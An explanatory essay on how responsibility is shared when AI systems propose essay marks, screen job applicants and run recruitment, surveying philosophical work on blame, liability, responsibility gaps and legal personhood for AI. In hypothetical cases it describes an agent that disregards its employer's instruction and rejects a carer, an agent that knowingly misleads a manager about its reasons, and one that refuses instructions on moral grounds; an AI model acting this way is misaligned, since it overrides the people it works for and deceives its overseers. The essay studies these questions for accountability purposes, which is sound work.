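# Sharing responsibility with AI in decisions about learning and work

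## What does it mean to share a responsibility with an AI system?

Schools, universities and employers have begun to use AI to propose marks for essays, tutor pupils, sort job applications and rate workers, tasks they used to leave to teachers, admissions tutors and managers. Students and employees ask chatbots what to study and whether to take a job. Often a person and a program each do part of the work, and people say that the two "share responsibility" for the result. That phrase can mean several different things, and a program can take on only some of them.

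Institutions make decisions about people when they mark, admit, discipline, hire, appraise or dismiss them. People also make decisions about their own learning and work, such as which course to take or whether to let a program draft an essay. A student who follows a chatbot's bad advice about a degree has usually wronged nobody else, but a university that gives the student the wrong mark owes them an explanation and perhaps a remedy. Most of the hard questions about responsibility therefore concern the deployer, meaning the school, university or employer that uses an AI system, rather than the company that built it.

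### One essay mark, five kinds of responsibility

Suppose a student hands in an essay. The university's marking software proposes 58 out of 100 and adds a paragraph of comments. The teacher has ninety essays to return by Friday. She skims this one, finds the comments plausible and approves the mark. The 58 keeps the student off an honours programme, and a second marker later concludes that the essay deserved 68. Who is responsible for the 58?

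The answer depends on the sense of "responsible". Much of the vocabulary goes back to the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart. Vincent's *A Structured Taxonomy of Responsibility Concepts* distinguishes six concepts and uses their differences to identify common sources of dispute. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) uses four. Five concepts are enough for the essay.

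Causal responsibility is the least demanding kind, since it belongs to anything that helped bring about the result. Porter and colleagues use a test from legal theory, in which a cause is a necessary element of a set of conditions that together suffice for the outcome. The software's proposal, the teacher's signature and the university's rule that a signed mark is valid were together enough to produce the 58. Without the proposal, the other two would not have been enough, so the software is a cause of the mark, as are the teacher and the university. This doesn't settle whether any of them is to blame. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility*, a person flips a switch and sets off an explosion that they had no reason to expect. They caused it, but it is doubtful that they deserve blame for it.

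Task responsibility is the duty, in the job-description sense, to see that a piece of work gets done. A person can pass it to someone else or to a machine. Porter and colleagues divide a role into tasks, moral duties and legal duties, and hold that an AI system can have only the tasks. They also ask whether a task suits whoever has it. The description should be clear, the work should be achievable with the support available, and it should not conflict with the holder's other duties. The software's task easily meets these conditions, but the teacher's new task of checking ninety proposals by Friday may not.

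Buddeberg (2026), in *Shared Responsibility for the Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, distinguishes three dimensions of responsibility: authorship of an action, with the liability that comes with it; answerability, which means having to give reasons for a decision to those it affects; and a duty of care for a task or area. She argues that debate about AI concentrates on authorship and liability, gives some attention to answerability and neglects care. In her view, a person who oversees an AI system must be able to follow its proposals, know well enough how it works, weigh the moral and legal aspects of each case, and have time for a proper review. When nobody can understand any longer how the system reached a result, she thinks the overseer cannot justify the result and can at best explain why people used the system.

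That last claim seems too strong for marking. The teacher can reread the essay, decide what mark it deserves and defend that mark with her own reasons, however the software reached its result. Buddeberg's worry is more serious where the person can't reach an answer independently, as when a program predicts that an applicant will resign within a year and the manager has only the prediction to go on.

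Someone is blameworthy when they deserve moral blame for a wrong. This normally requires some control over the wrong and some knowledge of it. Porter and colleagues add that the person must have fallen short of a moral duty or of the care that others can expect. The teacher could have read more closely, though not easily with ninety essays on her desk, and she may have had no reason to suspect that the software undervalues essays like this one. Perhaps she deserves a little blame and whoever set the deadline deserves more. On Porter and colleagues' account, the software deserves none because it cannot choose to act otherwise. Most philosophers agree that present systems cannot deserve blame, though for different reasons. Some of them add that with systems that learn, there may be cases in which no human meets the conditions either, which they call a responsibility gap.

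Liability is the legal duty to pay, repair or be punished, and it can exist without blame. An employer may have to pay for an employee's negligence even if it did nothing wrong. According to Porter and colleagues, no legal system treats an AI system as a legal person, so any liability an AI system creates must fall on a human being or an institution.

### Delegating a task and transferring responsibility

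So the software has a causal share in the 58 and the task of proposing it, while answerability, blame and liability stay with people and institutions. A professor who asks a teaching assistant to mark the essays also hands over a task and keeps duties of her own, but the assistant has duties too. He can explain the 58 to the student, apologise for it, and deserve blame if he was careless. Delegating to software instead takes a person out of part of the work without adding anyone who can answer for that part.

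Porter and colleagues call it illegitimate to talk of *transferring* moral responsibility to AI, and they point out that institutions can use such talk to play down their own part. *Delegated agency and moral responsibility in artificial intelligence* similarly treats AI failures as failures of governance that stem from human design choices and accountability arrangements, even when a system's opacity makes it harder to tell who did what.

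People can hand over tasks without moral loss, as they do with calculators and spelling checkers. But they can remain answerable for work they no longer do, and the more of the judgment they hand over, the less able they are to answer for it. Mühlhoff (2026), in *What does “delegation” mean in LLM use*, proposes measuring delegation to language models, the programs behind chatbots, by how much judgment the user delegates and how much control the user keeps over the knowledge the model draws on. A teacher who has read the essay and asks the model to turn her notes into polished feedback delegates little judgment and supplies the knowledge herself. A teacher who uploads the essay and types "mark this" delegates nearly all the judgment and doesn't control where the model's standards come from. Both end up with a paragraph of comments. Mühlhoff, who includes automated grading among his cases,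 argues that interfaces and institutional habits can hide how much the user has delegated. He thinks delegation threatens to become moral abdication when users no longer judge independently and could not justify the decision.

Buddeberg's title uses "shared" in another sense, to mean that people share responsibility with one another. Drawing on the philosophers Karl-Otto Apel and Iris Marion Young, she argues that everyone affected by the use of AI has some part in examining it, including the rules by which they judge it. At the university, students and teachers would then have some responsibility for whether the marking software is used and on what terms, well before anyone asks who must answer for a particular mark of 58.

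### Four degrees of sharing

How much of a decision people hand to software is a separate question from which responsibilities the software can hold. Engineers have graded the division of labour between people and machines for decades. The *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces this history from Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale for remotely operated undersea equipment, and includes the car industry's levels of automated driving. Four levels are enough for decisions about a mark or a job application.

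| Degree | An essay | A vacancy | If the person does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI supplies information | Software lists the passages that lack a source | Software extracts each applicant's qualifications | There is no decision |
| The AI recommends | Software proposes 58 and the teacher signs or changes it | Software ranks the applicants and a manager picks from the ranking | There is no decision |
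| The AI decides unless overridden | The 58 stands unless the teacher changes it by Friday | Software rejects the lowest-ranked applicants unless a manager steps in | The software's decision stands |
| The AI decides alone | The 58 goes on the record and no teacher sees it | Software rejects applicants and no manager looks | The software's decision stands |

When software goes from recommending to deciding unless overridden, the default changes. A teacher too busy to act would issue no marks under the first arrangement and ninety under the second. The software's formal role can also differ from its role in practice. In the essay case it only recommends, but if the teacher signs whatever it proposes, the students receive the same marks as if it had decided alone. Psychologists call the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it properly automation bias.

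Even supplying information involves some judgment. In *What We Give Up When We Let AI Decide*, Watkins describes Gradescope, a tool that scans handwritten mathematics answers and organises them before the teacher grades them. A program that puts two answers in the same pile has already treated them as alike in the ways that matter. Automation also changes human activity and does not merely replace it, as Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) point out in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*. A teacher who receives proposed marks, for example, has largely stopped marking and started checking.

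How much an AI system decides need not depend on how capable it is. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) grades agents, which are programs that carry out tasks of many steps, by the role left to the user. The roles run from operator at the lowest level of autonomy through collaborator, consultant and approver to observer at the highest. The paper defines autonomy as the extent to which developers design an agent to operate without the user's involvement, which makes it a design choice. A very capable agent has little autonomy if it must consult its user before each action, and a fairly limited one can run alone on simple, well-defined work. Similarly, a university could buy software that marks as well as its best examiner and still use it only to point out passages worth a second look.

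*Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) defines an application's allowed autonomy by the level of accountability an organisation is willing to assume for it, on a five-step scale whose informal labels run from "hands on" to "mind off". The paper expects most real applications to fall in the bottom three steps, where a person still gives instructions or supervises. On this approach, a university that wants its software to issue marks on its own should first ask whether it is prepared to answer for every one of them.

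### How a language model produces a mark

It would be easier to answer for a mark if the software could report how it arrived at it. A language model is a program that computes the probability of each possible next word, or part of a word, in a text. Its developers train it on an enormous amount of text, adjusting billions of numerical settings to improve its predictions, and then train it further to follow instructions. To mark an essay, the software combines the marking criteria, the essay and a request for a mark into one text, which the model continues. The model might give "58" a probability of 30% and "62" a probability of 20%. The software then picks one, often with an element of chance, so the same essay can get a different mark if it is marked again. The model contains no line of code that deducts five points for a missing counter-argument. Porter and colleagues describe this as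 a general feature of such systems, which produce outputs without a complete and explicit specification of how to do so.

The software produces rankings in much the same way. It can prompt the model to score each job application and then sort the scores, or it can prompt the model to pick the stronger of two applications at a time and count each application's wins. The two procedures can give different orders.

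The model generates the comments beneath the mark in the same way as the mark itself. If the software requests the mark first, the model writes its comments after "58" and will tend to give reasons that suit a 58. If the software requests the comments first, the model generates the mark from text that already includes them. Many recent models also write out long working before they answer, which often improves the answer. But the working is also generated text, and it may leave out something that affected the mark, such as the essay's length or a phrase typical of second-language writers.

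The order in which a language model is asked for a verdict and an explanation can matter a good deal. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) kept the conflict in each moral dilemma the same but varied how the story was told and how the judgment was requested, including that order. The models' verdicts depended on the set-up, and in many cases so did whether they cleared or blamed the narrator. Marking criteria leave less room for this kind of drift than moral dilemmas do, so the effect on essay marks may well be smaller, but it is still a reason to test a marking system with more than one form of question before trusting it. AALHE, an American association for the assessment of learning in higher education, rightly treats the central issue as whether the scores are meaningful, consistent and in line with expert judgment, and not simply whether a model can generate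 them.

When a teacher gives reasons for a mark of 58, she commits herself to them. The student can hold her to what she said, and if her reasons do not support a 58, she has to change the mark. Nobody is committed to a model's comments in that way until a person adopts them. *Hardwiring Hercules* (Cox, 2026) summarises a reply from defenders of machine decisions, that the human mind is a black box as well. They are partly right. The teacher may not know why she chose 58 rather than 62, and the reasons she gives afterwards may not be what moved her, but the student can still hold her to them.

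### Would the reason survive a more accurate machine?

The defenders whom Cox describes go further, arguing that human decision-makers can also be biased and disrespectful, so the objections show only the need for a better decision, whoever makes it. Whether this argument works depends on the objector's reason for keeping the judgment human. A reason based on accuracy disappears if the AI judges as well as people do, but a reason that doesn't depend on accuracy remains.

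Some reasons for keeping people involved in marking would no longer apply if the university's software marked as well as its most careful examiners. These reasons are accuracy-based, and one example is that the software marks down students who write in a second language. Other reasons are accuracy-independent, such as the view that the university owes a student who loses a place a conversation with someone who can change the mark. A demand for explanation can be of either kind. If someone wants reasons in order to catch mistakes, the demand is accuracy-based and weakens as mistakes become rare. It is accuracy-independent if they think people have a right to hear why an institution has turned them down.

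In *Bearing the Moral Weight*, Susienka gives a reason for human decision-making that does not depend on accuracy. She argues that when a decision deeply affects a person's life, that person deserves to have it made by someone who appreciates what is at stake for them, even if human experts would agree that the AI's decision was correct. She distinguishes this from the responsibility gap, which is mostly about who must account for a bad outcome. Her examples are judges, doctors and fellow citizens, and it would take further argument to show that her claim also covers dismissals or essay marks. Even where it does apply, other considerations may outweigh it. For example, a university might accept that students deserve a human reader and still decide that fast feedback on weekly exercises matters more.

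Saying that a system is "as accurate as people" also obscures a choice about which errors count. Susienka gives the case of a bank whose lending software is designed to keep out risky borrowers, even if it refuses some safe ones. An employer can likewise set up a screening tool that rarely lets a weak candidate through but rejects many good ones. Both tools may do exactly what their owners want. Essay marks can't be checked against a later event, such as a loan default, so their accuracy can mean little more than agreement with careful examiners, who do not always agree with one another.

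The distinction is useful to anyone writing a rule that keeps a person in charge. If the reason for the rule is accuracy-based, the rule should set a date for retesting the software, because the reason may no longer hold by then. A better test score doesn't justify dropping a rule whose reason is accuracy-independent.

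## Can an AI system itself be responsible?

The marking software that proposed the 58 had one narrow task, and a teacher signed off its work, so few people would think of blaming it. AI agents are a harder case because they do more on their own. Suppose an employer gives an agent the whole first stage of recruitment. It reads the applications, emails people about missing documents, decides whom to interview and sends the rejections. The employer has told it to ignore career breaks, but it rejects Maria, a well-qualified applicant who spent four years caring for her father. In its written reasoning, it counts the gap in her employment against her. Most people would blame a human recruiter who did this. Does it make sense to blame the agent?

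### The usual conditions, and how far an agent meets them

List (2021), in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, sets three conditions for holding an entity responsible. It must control which option it takes. It must have the information it needs to judge its options morally, or reasonable access to it. It must be a moral agent, able to judge that an option is right or wrong and to act on that judgment. Many philosophers would add that the entity must be a fit target of blame, so that resenting or punishing it makes sense.

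On control, List (2024) argues in *Can AI systems have free will?* that an entity has free will if it pursues goals in the light of something like beliefs, has more than one course of action open to it, and acts as it does because of those goals and beliefs. He counts a system as meeting these conditions if the best explanations of its behaviour treat it that way. The recruitment agent does fairly well on this test, since the easiest explanation of Maria's rejection is that the agent was looking for reliable staff and took her career break as a bad sign. Porter and colleagues excuse software on the ground that it cannot choose to act otherwise. List could reply that the agent could have invited Maria to an interview in the same everyday sense in which a recruiter could have. The disagreement is largely about how strong a sense of "could have" responsibility requires. List's reading has the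 advantage that judges already use something close to it when they distinguish a planned crime from harm done by a sleepwalker.

The agent does about as well on knowledge. It had Maria's application and the instruction about career breaks, and developers train language models on text that includes a great deal about discrimination. It didn't have Maria's own account, but a recruiter who never called her wouldn't have had it either.

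Moral agency is much more doubtful. List borrows a test from the philosopher Philip Pettit, who asks whether an entity is "conversable", meaning that people can challenge its conduct with reasons and get reasons back. In 2021 List thought existing systems fell well short. Chatbots now give reasons at length and often change their answer when a user objects, so an inability to converse no longer rules them out. But a system responds to reasons only if good reasons change its answers and irrelevant things mostly don't, and *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* found that verdicts on the same moral conflict depended on how someone told the story. An employer could test a system by giving it a sound argument against its rejection of an applicant and then, in a fresh run, a bad argument that is just as insistent. A system that gives way both times is responding to pressure.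 People also give way to pressure, so the results would be a matter of degree, and a future system might do better than a tired manager.

Greater autonomy gives an AI system more control. An agent that runs a recruitment for a week without consulting anyone takes more of the decisive steps than software that sorts a list, and it leaves people fewer chances to step in. An essay on AIhub, a website about AI research, gives speed as one reason responsibility becomes hard to assign, because autonomous systems can act before a person could stop them. But a fox also acts without supervision, and nobody thinks it is morally responsible for killing hens. When the employer lets the agent reject applications as well as sort them, the agent gains control over what happens to Maria, but it does not get any better at understanding why it is wrong to reject someone for having looked after her father.

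### The analogy with companies

The word "agent" causes some confusion here. List quotes a 2004 claim by Luciano Floridi and his co-author Sanders that something can be a moral agent without free will or mental states. They meant that its actions can do good or harm, and they kept this separate from responsibility. In their sense, the recruitment agent is a moral agent because it wronged Maria. That gives the employer reason to correct it or switch it off, but doesn't establish whether it deserves blame.

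List defends the stronger claim that an AI system could in principle be responsible, and he argues from the case of companies. In 1987 the passenger ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* sank in the English Channel and almost two hundred people died. An inquiry found the ferry company careless at every level, yet the law held nobody responsible to a degree that seemed to match the harm. List follows Pettit in thinking that the company itself could have been held responsible, in addition to the people in it. A well-run company pursues goals, and it can judge and change its own conduct through bodies such as an ethics committee. If a company can be responsible, List argues, then being made of electronics doesn't in principle prevent an AI system from being responsible too. The system would still have to meet the three conditions, which he thought existing systems did not. He doesn't claim that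 wanting someone to blame is enough, since people don't blame a hurricane when they can find nobody else.

One difficulty is that companies consist of people. When a ferry company comes to see its procedures as negligent, its directors and staff have come to see them that way, and some of them may be ashamed. List replies that it only matters whether the company as a whole responds to reasons, however that comes about. He concedes that the two cases differ, because people make up a company but typically only design and deploy an AI system. His reply may be good enough for moral judgment, but it is less convincing for blame, since much of the point of blaming a company is that the people inside it hear the blame and act on it.

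The analogy also has a more immediate use, because Maria's employer is a company. If companies can be responsible over and above their staff, Maria already has a non-human agent to hold responsible, even if no individual manager did much wrong. List proposes that regulators allow autonomous AI in high-stakes settings only if the system is itself fit to bear responsibility or its legal representatives take the responsibility over. *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Liability*, a reply to List, objects that requiring moral AI is too onerous, given the technical difficulties and the other ways of checking a system's quality. It adds that agreements to transfer liability can plausibly fill a responsibility gap only where there are independent grounds for holding the group responsible. *Uncovering the gap* (2025) likewise argues that the responsibility gap comes down either to the old problem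 of many hands, where many people each contribute to a harm, or to the responsibility of collectives.

Some philosophers prefer to spread responsibility over all the people and programs that produced a decision. In Maria's case, these would include the manager who wrote the instructions, the company that sold the agent and the agent itself. This is a good way to avoid overlooking a contributor. But the agent would still be only causally responsible unless it met the conditions for the other kinds of responsibility.

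### Ships, rivers and ownerless software

Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, set such conditions aside. They treat personhood as a bundle of rights and duties that a society gives an entity, often to solve a practical problem, and they think a society can give some of these without the rest. One of their models is maritime law. Because a ship's owner may live abroad or hide behind shell companies, a court can arrest the ship itself and sell it to pay a claim. New Zealand made the Whanganui River a legal person in 2017 without having to decide that the river was conscious.

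The hardest case Leibo and colleagues consider is an agent that earns money to pay for its own servers and keeps running after its owner has died. If it harms someone, a court could seize its funds or order its software shut down. They reject the simpler rule that every AI system must have a registered owner or guardian as insufficient, because owners die or hide, and a known owner may still argue that they neither controlled nor foresaw what the system did.

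This is a sensible answer for ownerless systems, but schools and employers rarely use one. Maria knows which company turned her down, and it has an address and a bank account. A student who relied on an anonymous online tutor might be in the position that Leibo and colleagues describe. Even then, a court can seize only the funds it can find, and software copied to several countries is harder to seize than a ship. If an owner pleads that they could not have foreseen the harm, lawmakers can refuse to accept the plea. List himself suggests strict liability, which makes owners or operators pay without proof of fault, where it is unrealistic to turn a system into a responsible agent.

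### Would blaming the machine do any good?

*Artificial agency, consciousness, and the criteria for moral agency* states the traditional objection that praise and punishment make sense only for beings that can feel things like pride and shame. Some philosophers go further and say that a system that feels nothing cannot value anything, so it cannot act for moral reasons. If they are right, the recruitment agent fails the condition of moral agency as well, however well it argues. Companies are a problem for the traditional objection, because people often blame them even though a company as such feels no shame. Defenders can reply that the company's members feel it, but they cannot say the same of software.

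In *The point of blaming AI systems*, Altehenger and Menges consider what blame does for people. One supposed function is retribution, giving the guilty the suffering they deserve. They doubt that retribution is valuable at all, and they think it would probably fail with AI systems, which plausibly have no painful experiences and no obvious interests that blame could set back. But blame also changes how its target behaves, and they think several of its useful functions would still work with AI systems. They conclude that there is some reason to blame AI systems, though other reasons may outweigh it. They treat whether the systems deserve blame as a separate question.

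Even this modest reason seems weak in Maria's case. If she tells the agent that it treated her unfairly, it may apologise and reconsider, but a conversation does not normally change a language model's numerical settings. Unless the product stores a note of her complaint, the next carer who applies may get the same treatment. Maria would do better to complain to the employer, who can change the instructions or the checks, or to the developer, who can retrain the model, because a lasting correction requires one of these changes.

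Blaming a machine may also reduce the blame people receive. *Who's to Blame?*, by Meier, Wylie and Laham, reports three studies in which 628 participants judged written scenarios from areas such as automated driving, medicine and the military. In the first two, participants blamed agents for violating norms, and this effect did not differ between humans and machines. In the third, blame for one agent reduced blame for the other. The scenarios were imaginary and far removed from recruitment, so the size of the effect in a real dispute is unknown. But if applicants react in the same way, an employer benefits when they blame the software.

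The philosopher P. F. Strawson called responses such as resentment and gratitude "reactive attitudes". People withhold them when someone has an excuse, such as not knowing, or is exempt, as a small child is. They may instead take what Strawson called the objective attitude toward those who are exempt, and think about how to manage, treat or train them. Tollon (2023), in *Responsibility gaps and the reactive attitudes*, argues that the objective attitude is the right one toward AI systems, even those that behave like agents. An employee may be furious with a scheduling agent, but she has no more reason to resent it than a car that breaks down. Tollon argues that this holds for answerability and accountability, and also for attributability, which concerns whether an action expresses the agent's own character or values. He therefore thinks AI systems do not disrupt the ordinary ways of holding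 people responsible.

A deeper disagreement lies behind many of these arguments, which Oimann and Tollon (2024) describe as a question of metaphysical priority. On one view, there are facts about who is responsible, and people try to get those facts right when they blame someone. On the other, the practice of blaming comes first, and being responsible is a matter of one's place in it. List's remark about the hurricane fits the first view, since he wants to know whether an entity has the right capacities before anyone blames it. Leibo and colleagues are much closer to the second. On their view, a society that found it useful to sanction AI systems would not be making a mistake about what the systems are, though on List's view it might be.

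### Legal personhood as a shield

Lawmakers could give an AI system legal personhood without answering that question. In 2017 a European Parliament report recommended that the European Commission explore a status of "electronic persons" for the most sophisticated robots, which would make them responsible for repairing the damage they cause. Bryson, Diamantis and Grant (2017) argue against the idea in *Of, For, and By the People*. They discuss earlier legal fictions of this kind that led to abuse or incoherence, and conclude that the difficulty of holding electronic persons accountable outweighs the "highly precarious" moral interests that personhood might protect.

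In recruitment, an employer could abuse legal personhood for AI by registering its agent as a person and giving it a thousand pounds. If Maria won a claim against the agent, she could collect only what was left of that money, and the employer would owe her nothing. List anticipates this danger and says that the system's responsibility may have to be backed by assets, guarantees or insurance. Maria would then get her money, but it would come from the employer or the firm that built the agent, and the law could require them to insure themselves instead. Where there is a known deployer, then, making the agent a legal person seems to add nothing except a way to avoid liability.

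### Would a school's or an employer's duties shrink?

If the positive case is right and some future recruitment agent meets every condition, Maria could reasonably blame it, but this would not give her a reason to blame her would-be employer less. Several people or systems can each be fully responsible for the same act, as two burglars are when they plan and carry out a break-in together. Kiener even argues, in *AI and Responsibility*, that AI creates an abundance of responsibility where others see a gap.

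A human recruiter is a responsible agent, but hiring one does not release an employer from its own duties. When a recruiter discriminates, the company still owes the applicant an explanation and a remedy, because it invited the application and made the decision in its own name. A university is in the same position when an examiner gives an unfair mark. Even if the marking software were as responsible as the examiner, the student with the 58 could still expect the university to correct an unfair mark.

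List does say that people answer for a system's actions only if they played certain roles, such as knowingly operating it, authorising its use or designing it. He compares makers of AI systems with parents, who are not normally responsible for what their adult children do. The comparison doesn't help an employer, who, unlike a parent, chooses the system, sets its tasks and can switch it off. Gong (2025) proposes that when nobody seems responsible for a bad outcome, responsibility should fall mainly on people who voluntarily took the step that put the situation out of control and who expected to benefit from doing so. A company that lets an agent send rejections unchecked to save its managers' time fits this description closely.

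Calling an AI system a moral agent need not protect the people behind it from blame. *Folk Understanding of Artificial Moral Agency* (2025) describes a functionalist view, on which some systems count as moral agents because treating them that way benefits the people their actions affect. On this view, humans who are causally accountable for what a system does still deserve praise or blame, whether or not they intended it.

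An individual manager might be less to blame, however, if an agent capable of moral judgment knowingly misled her about why it had rejected Maria. She would have the same excuse as a manager whose trusted colleague lied to her. The excuse would hold only if she had checked the agent's work as carefully as she should have, and it would not cover the company, which would still owe Maria a fair decision.

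An AI system that meets List's condition of moral agency might even create new problems for the employer, because it can judge that an instruction is wrong and act on that judgment. If a manager told it to screen out applicants with career breaks, it might refuse, and the company would have to decide what to do with a system that can refuse on moral grounds. Many employers would probably prefer a system that follows instructions, but that system would be a tool, and they would be responsible for how they used it.

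## If an AI-assisted decision goes wrong, is anyone to blame?

If a hiring system cannot deserve blame for a bad decision, and no person or organisation deserves it either, there is a responsibility gap. Philosophers tend to discuss such gaps in the context of weapons and self-driving cars, so it is worth testing the idea on an ordinary job application.

Suppose Daniel applies to be a shift supervisor at a logistics company. The company uses a screening tool that predicts whether an applicant will still be in the job after a year. A software vendor built it by training a model on the records of former employees at many firms, and the company's personnel department set the pass mark at 60 out of 100. Daniel is one of the strongest candidates, but the tool gives him 54, and a recruiter with three hundred applications to get through follows it and rejects him. Daniel has had five jobs in four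 years, all of them fixed-term contracts that he completed. In the vendor's records, people with a string of short jobs tended to leave early, so the model learned to mark them down without distinguishing those who quit from those whose contracts ran out.

### An argument that nobody is to blame

The term "responsibility gap" comes from Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*. His argument has four steps.

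1. It is just to hold people responsible for an outcome only if they knew the relevant facts and could freely choose between alternatives in the light of them.
2. With an ordinary machine, somebody meets this condition. The operator knows from the manual how the machine should behave and answers for its normal operation, and the manufacturer answers for defects.
3. A learning machine can change the rules it follows while it is in use. Neither the manufacturer nor the operator can then predict or control what it will do in a particular case.
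4. It will therefore sometimes cause harm for which it would be unjust to hold anyone responsible.

Someone who burns a house down with a candle is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is. Matthias contrasts this with a lift system that learns the traffic patterns of an office tower and leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, so that he misses a meeting. The manufacturer can reply that the lift has changed its own settings since the sale, and might be able to prove that waiting times will approach the minimum in the long run, but this doesn't help the executive. Such a system learns by trial and error, so its mistakes are part of how it works. Matthias doesn't expect people to give up these machines. He thinks society needs them for tasks that simpler programs can't do, and that human supervision is often impossible, in principle or because it costs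 too much.

The argument is weaker for Daniel's tool than for the lift. A vendor can train a screening model, test it and then leave its settings unchanged until the next update. Daniel's vendor could have run invented applications through the tool, including some from people on fixed-term contracts, and seen the scores fall. It couldn't have found the rule by inspecting the model's settings because, as Matthias points out, people can only infer what a neural network has learned from its behaviour. Someone would have had to think of the right test, and nobody can think of every test. Cost is a poor excuse, though. One of Matthias's cases is software that diagnoses lung cancer in remote areas where there is no experienced pathologist to check the result, but Daniel's employer could have paid someone to read his application and chose not to.

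More generally, the first step doesn't settle what people need to control. Matthias concedes in a footnote that the lift's manufacturer might be responsible for selling such lifts without a proper warning, but he treats this as a separate point. In Daniel's case it is the main point, since he mostly objects to how the company used the tool. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025) compares the user of an autonomous system to a driver who knows she has epilepsy, has a seizure at the wheel and injures a cyclist. She couldn't control the car during the seizure, but most people would hold her responsible because she knew the risk when she set off. An employer likewise knows that its tool will wrongly reject some applicants, even if it doesn't know which ones.

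This comparison makes blame seem a little too easy to establish. Every driver knows that they might hit a cyclist, but people don't blame a careful driver for a crash that care could not have prevented. The driver with epilepsy is to blame because the risk she took was unreasonable. Likewise, Daniel's employer is to blame if it used the tool unreasonably, for example by never asking the vendor which kinds of applicant the tool gets wrong. If it asked, tested the tool and took sensible precautions, it may have a good excuse.

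Sparrow (2007), in *Killer robots*, reaches a conclusion like Matthias's by elimination. He imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who are surrendering. The programmers may have warned its buyers that it could attack the wrong targets, and an autonomous system can make choices that they neither predicted nor encouraged. The officer who sent it out accepted a risk, as officers do when they order long-range artillery fire, but Sparrow thinks this comparison fails once a weapon really chooses its own targets. He also finds it hard to see how anyone could punish the machine. He allows that people could insist on holding the officer responsible, but officers would then sometimes bear the entire responsibility for actions over which they had no control. Danaher (2017), in *How to Plug the Robot Responsibility Gap*, calls Sparrow's paper the classic statement of the argument.

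Sparrow concludes that using such weapons would be unethical, because an army owes its enemies at least that someone can be held responsible for their deaths. An employer owes a rejected applicant much less, so a gap in responsibility would not be enough by itself to rule out screening tools. But Sparrow also argues that giving a person the final decision does not remove the problem if that person depends on the machine for the facts, as a fighter pilot does when software labels an approaching aircraft as a threat. This applies directly to Daniel's recruiter, who made the final decision but in practice had little more than the 54 to go on.

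### Four gaps in one rejection

So far "responsible" has mostly meant blameworthy. In *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) argue that AI can create gaps in four kinds of responsibility, and that each gap has its own causes.

The culpability gap, which Matthias described, opens when so many people and systems contribute to a result, or a system is so unpredictable, that everybody has a legitimate excuse. In Daniel's case, the vendor can say that the tool was accurate overall and that the company chose the pass mark. The company can say that it relied on a specialist's product. The recruiter can say that she followed company policy and could not see what produced the score. As a remedy, Santoni de Sio and Mecacci propose organising the work so that at least one person in the chain of design and use understands what the system can and can't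 do, knows that others may rightly hold them to account for it, and is able to do what the role requires. If the company had given a personnel manager the training and the authority to suspend the tool, that manager would have had no good excuse for never asking about fixed-term workers.

Moral accountability is also called answerability. Daniel writes to ask why the company turned him down, and the recruiter can tell him only that he scored below 60. The vendor's engineers may not know why either, and if they do, the vendor may keep the explanation secret for commercial reasons. The remedy is for the people who use a system to understand enough about how it works, and about their own part in the decision, to explain both.

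Software that explains its own outputs might help, but Santoni de Sio and Mecacci think it is neither sufficient nor always necessary. It may give experts an explanation too late for anyone to act on it. And a manager who knowingly uses an unpredictable system can still answer for the choice to use it. Daniel's employer could explain why it lets a prediction about staying in the job decide who gets an interview. Daniel could fairly ask for that explanation, but he wanted one about himself.

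Public accountability is the duty of public bodies to explain and justify what they do to a forum that can question and judge them. A private logistics company has no such duty, but a city council or state school that hired with the same tool would. The gap in public accountability has an organisational cause as well as a technical one. Officials who once met people face to face and used their own discretion now follow a system, and the discretion passes to programmers and data analysts, often at private companies that no elected body can question. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci cite the failures of digital welfare systems in some American states, where private contractors could not or would not explain what had gone wrong. They want public officials to remain able and willing to understand the system and answer to the public for it.

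Active responsibility is the forward-looking duty to make sure that a system doesn't harm people and, ideally, benefits them. A gap opens when those involved don't realise that they have this duty, or lack the skill, time or motivation to carry it out. The vendor's engineers may think their job is only to make accurate predictions. The personnel department assumes that the vendor checked for unfairness, and the recruiter assumes that the personnel department did. The remedy is to give all of them the knowledge, opportunity and motivation to act on their duties, and to help managers and designers notice when the values at stake conflict. This gap matters most for Daniel, because he might not have been wronged if anybody had treated fixed-term workers as their concern.

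Santoni de Sio and Mecacci group the remedies under meaningful human control, which requires that a system respond to the relevant human reasons and that its outcomes trace back to a person who understands it. *Responsibility Gaps*, a survey of the debate, objects that grouping the four gaps invites confusion, because closing the other three could leave the original gap, the one in blame, open. That is correct, since the company could explain everything to Daniel, retrain its staff and still have nobody who deserved blame for the first mistake. But the gap in blame isn't necessarily the most important of the four, and Daniel may well care more about getting an interview.

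### The older problem of many hands

The political theorist Dennis Thompson described the problem of many hands in 1980, well before Matthias wrote. The sinking of the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* is a standard example. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* distinguishes this problem from a responsibility gap. In the ferry case several people were responsible, and the difficulty was finding out who they were and how much responsibility each should bear. With a true gap, no investigation would find a responsible person.

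A responsibility gap can also arise without a machine. *Responsibility Gaps* recounts a case from Pettit in which three members of an employee-owned firm decide whether to cut pay to fund new safety measures. The cut goes ahead only if a majority supports it on each of three issues. Each member votes no on a different issue, so every issue passes two to one, and the firm imposes a pay cut that every member opposed. An employee who feels wronged can't easily blame any of the three members.

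If Daniel had been screened with a printed form that deducted ten points for every job that lasted less than a year, responsibility would still be spread over the vendor that sold the form, the company that set the pass mark and the recruiter who added up the points. But somebody would have written the rule about short jobs, and anyone could read it. Daniel could object to it, and its author would have to defend or change it. By contrast, nobody wrote the rule that the model follows, and people may not know it exists until someone tests for it. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci similarly argue that bureaucracies and corporations produced gaps in blame long before machine learning, and that AI's opacity makes it harder for any individual to meet the conditions of intention, foresight and control.

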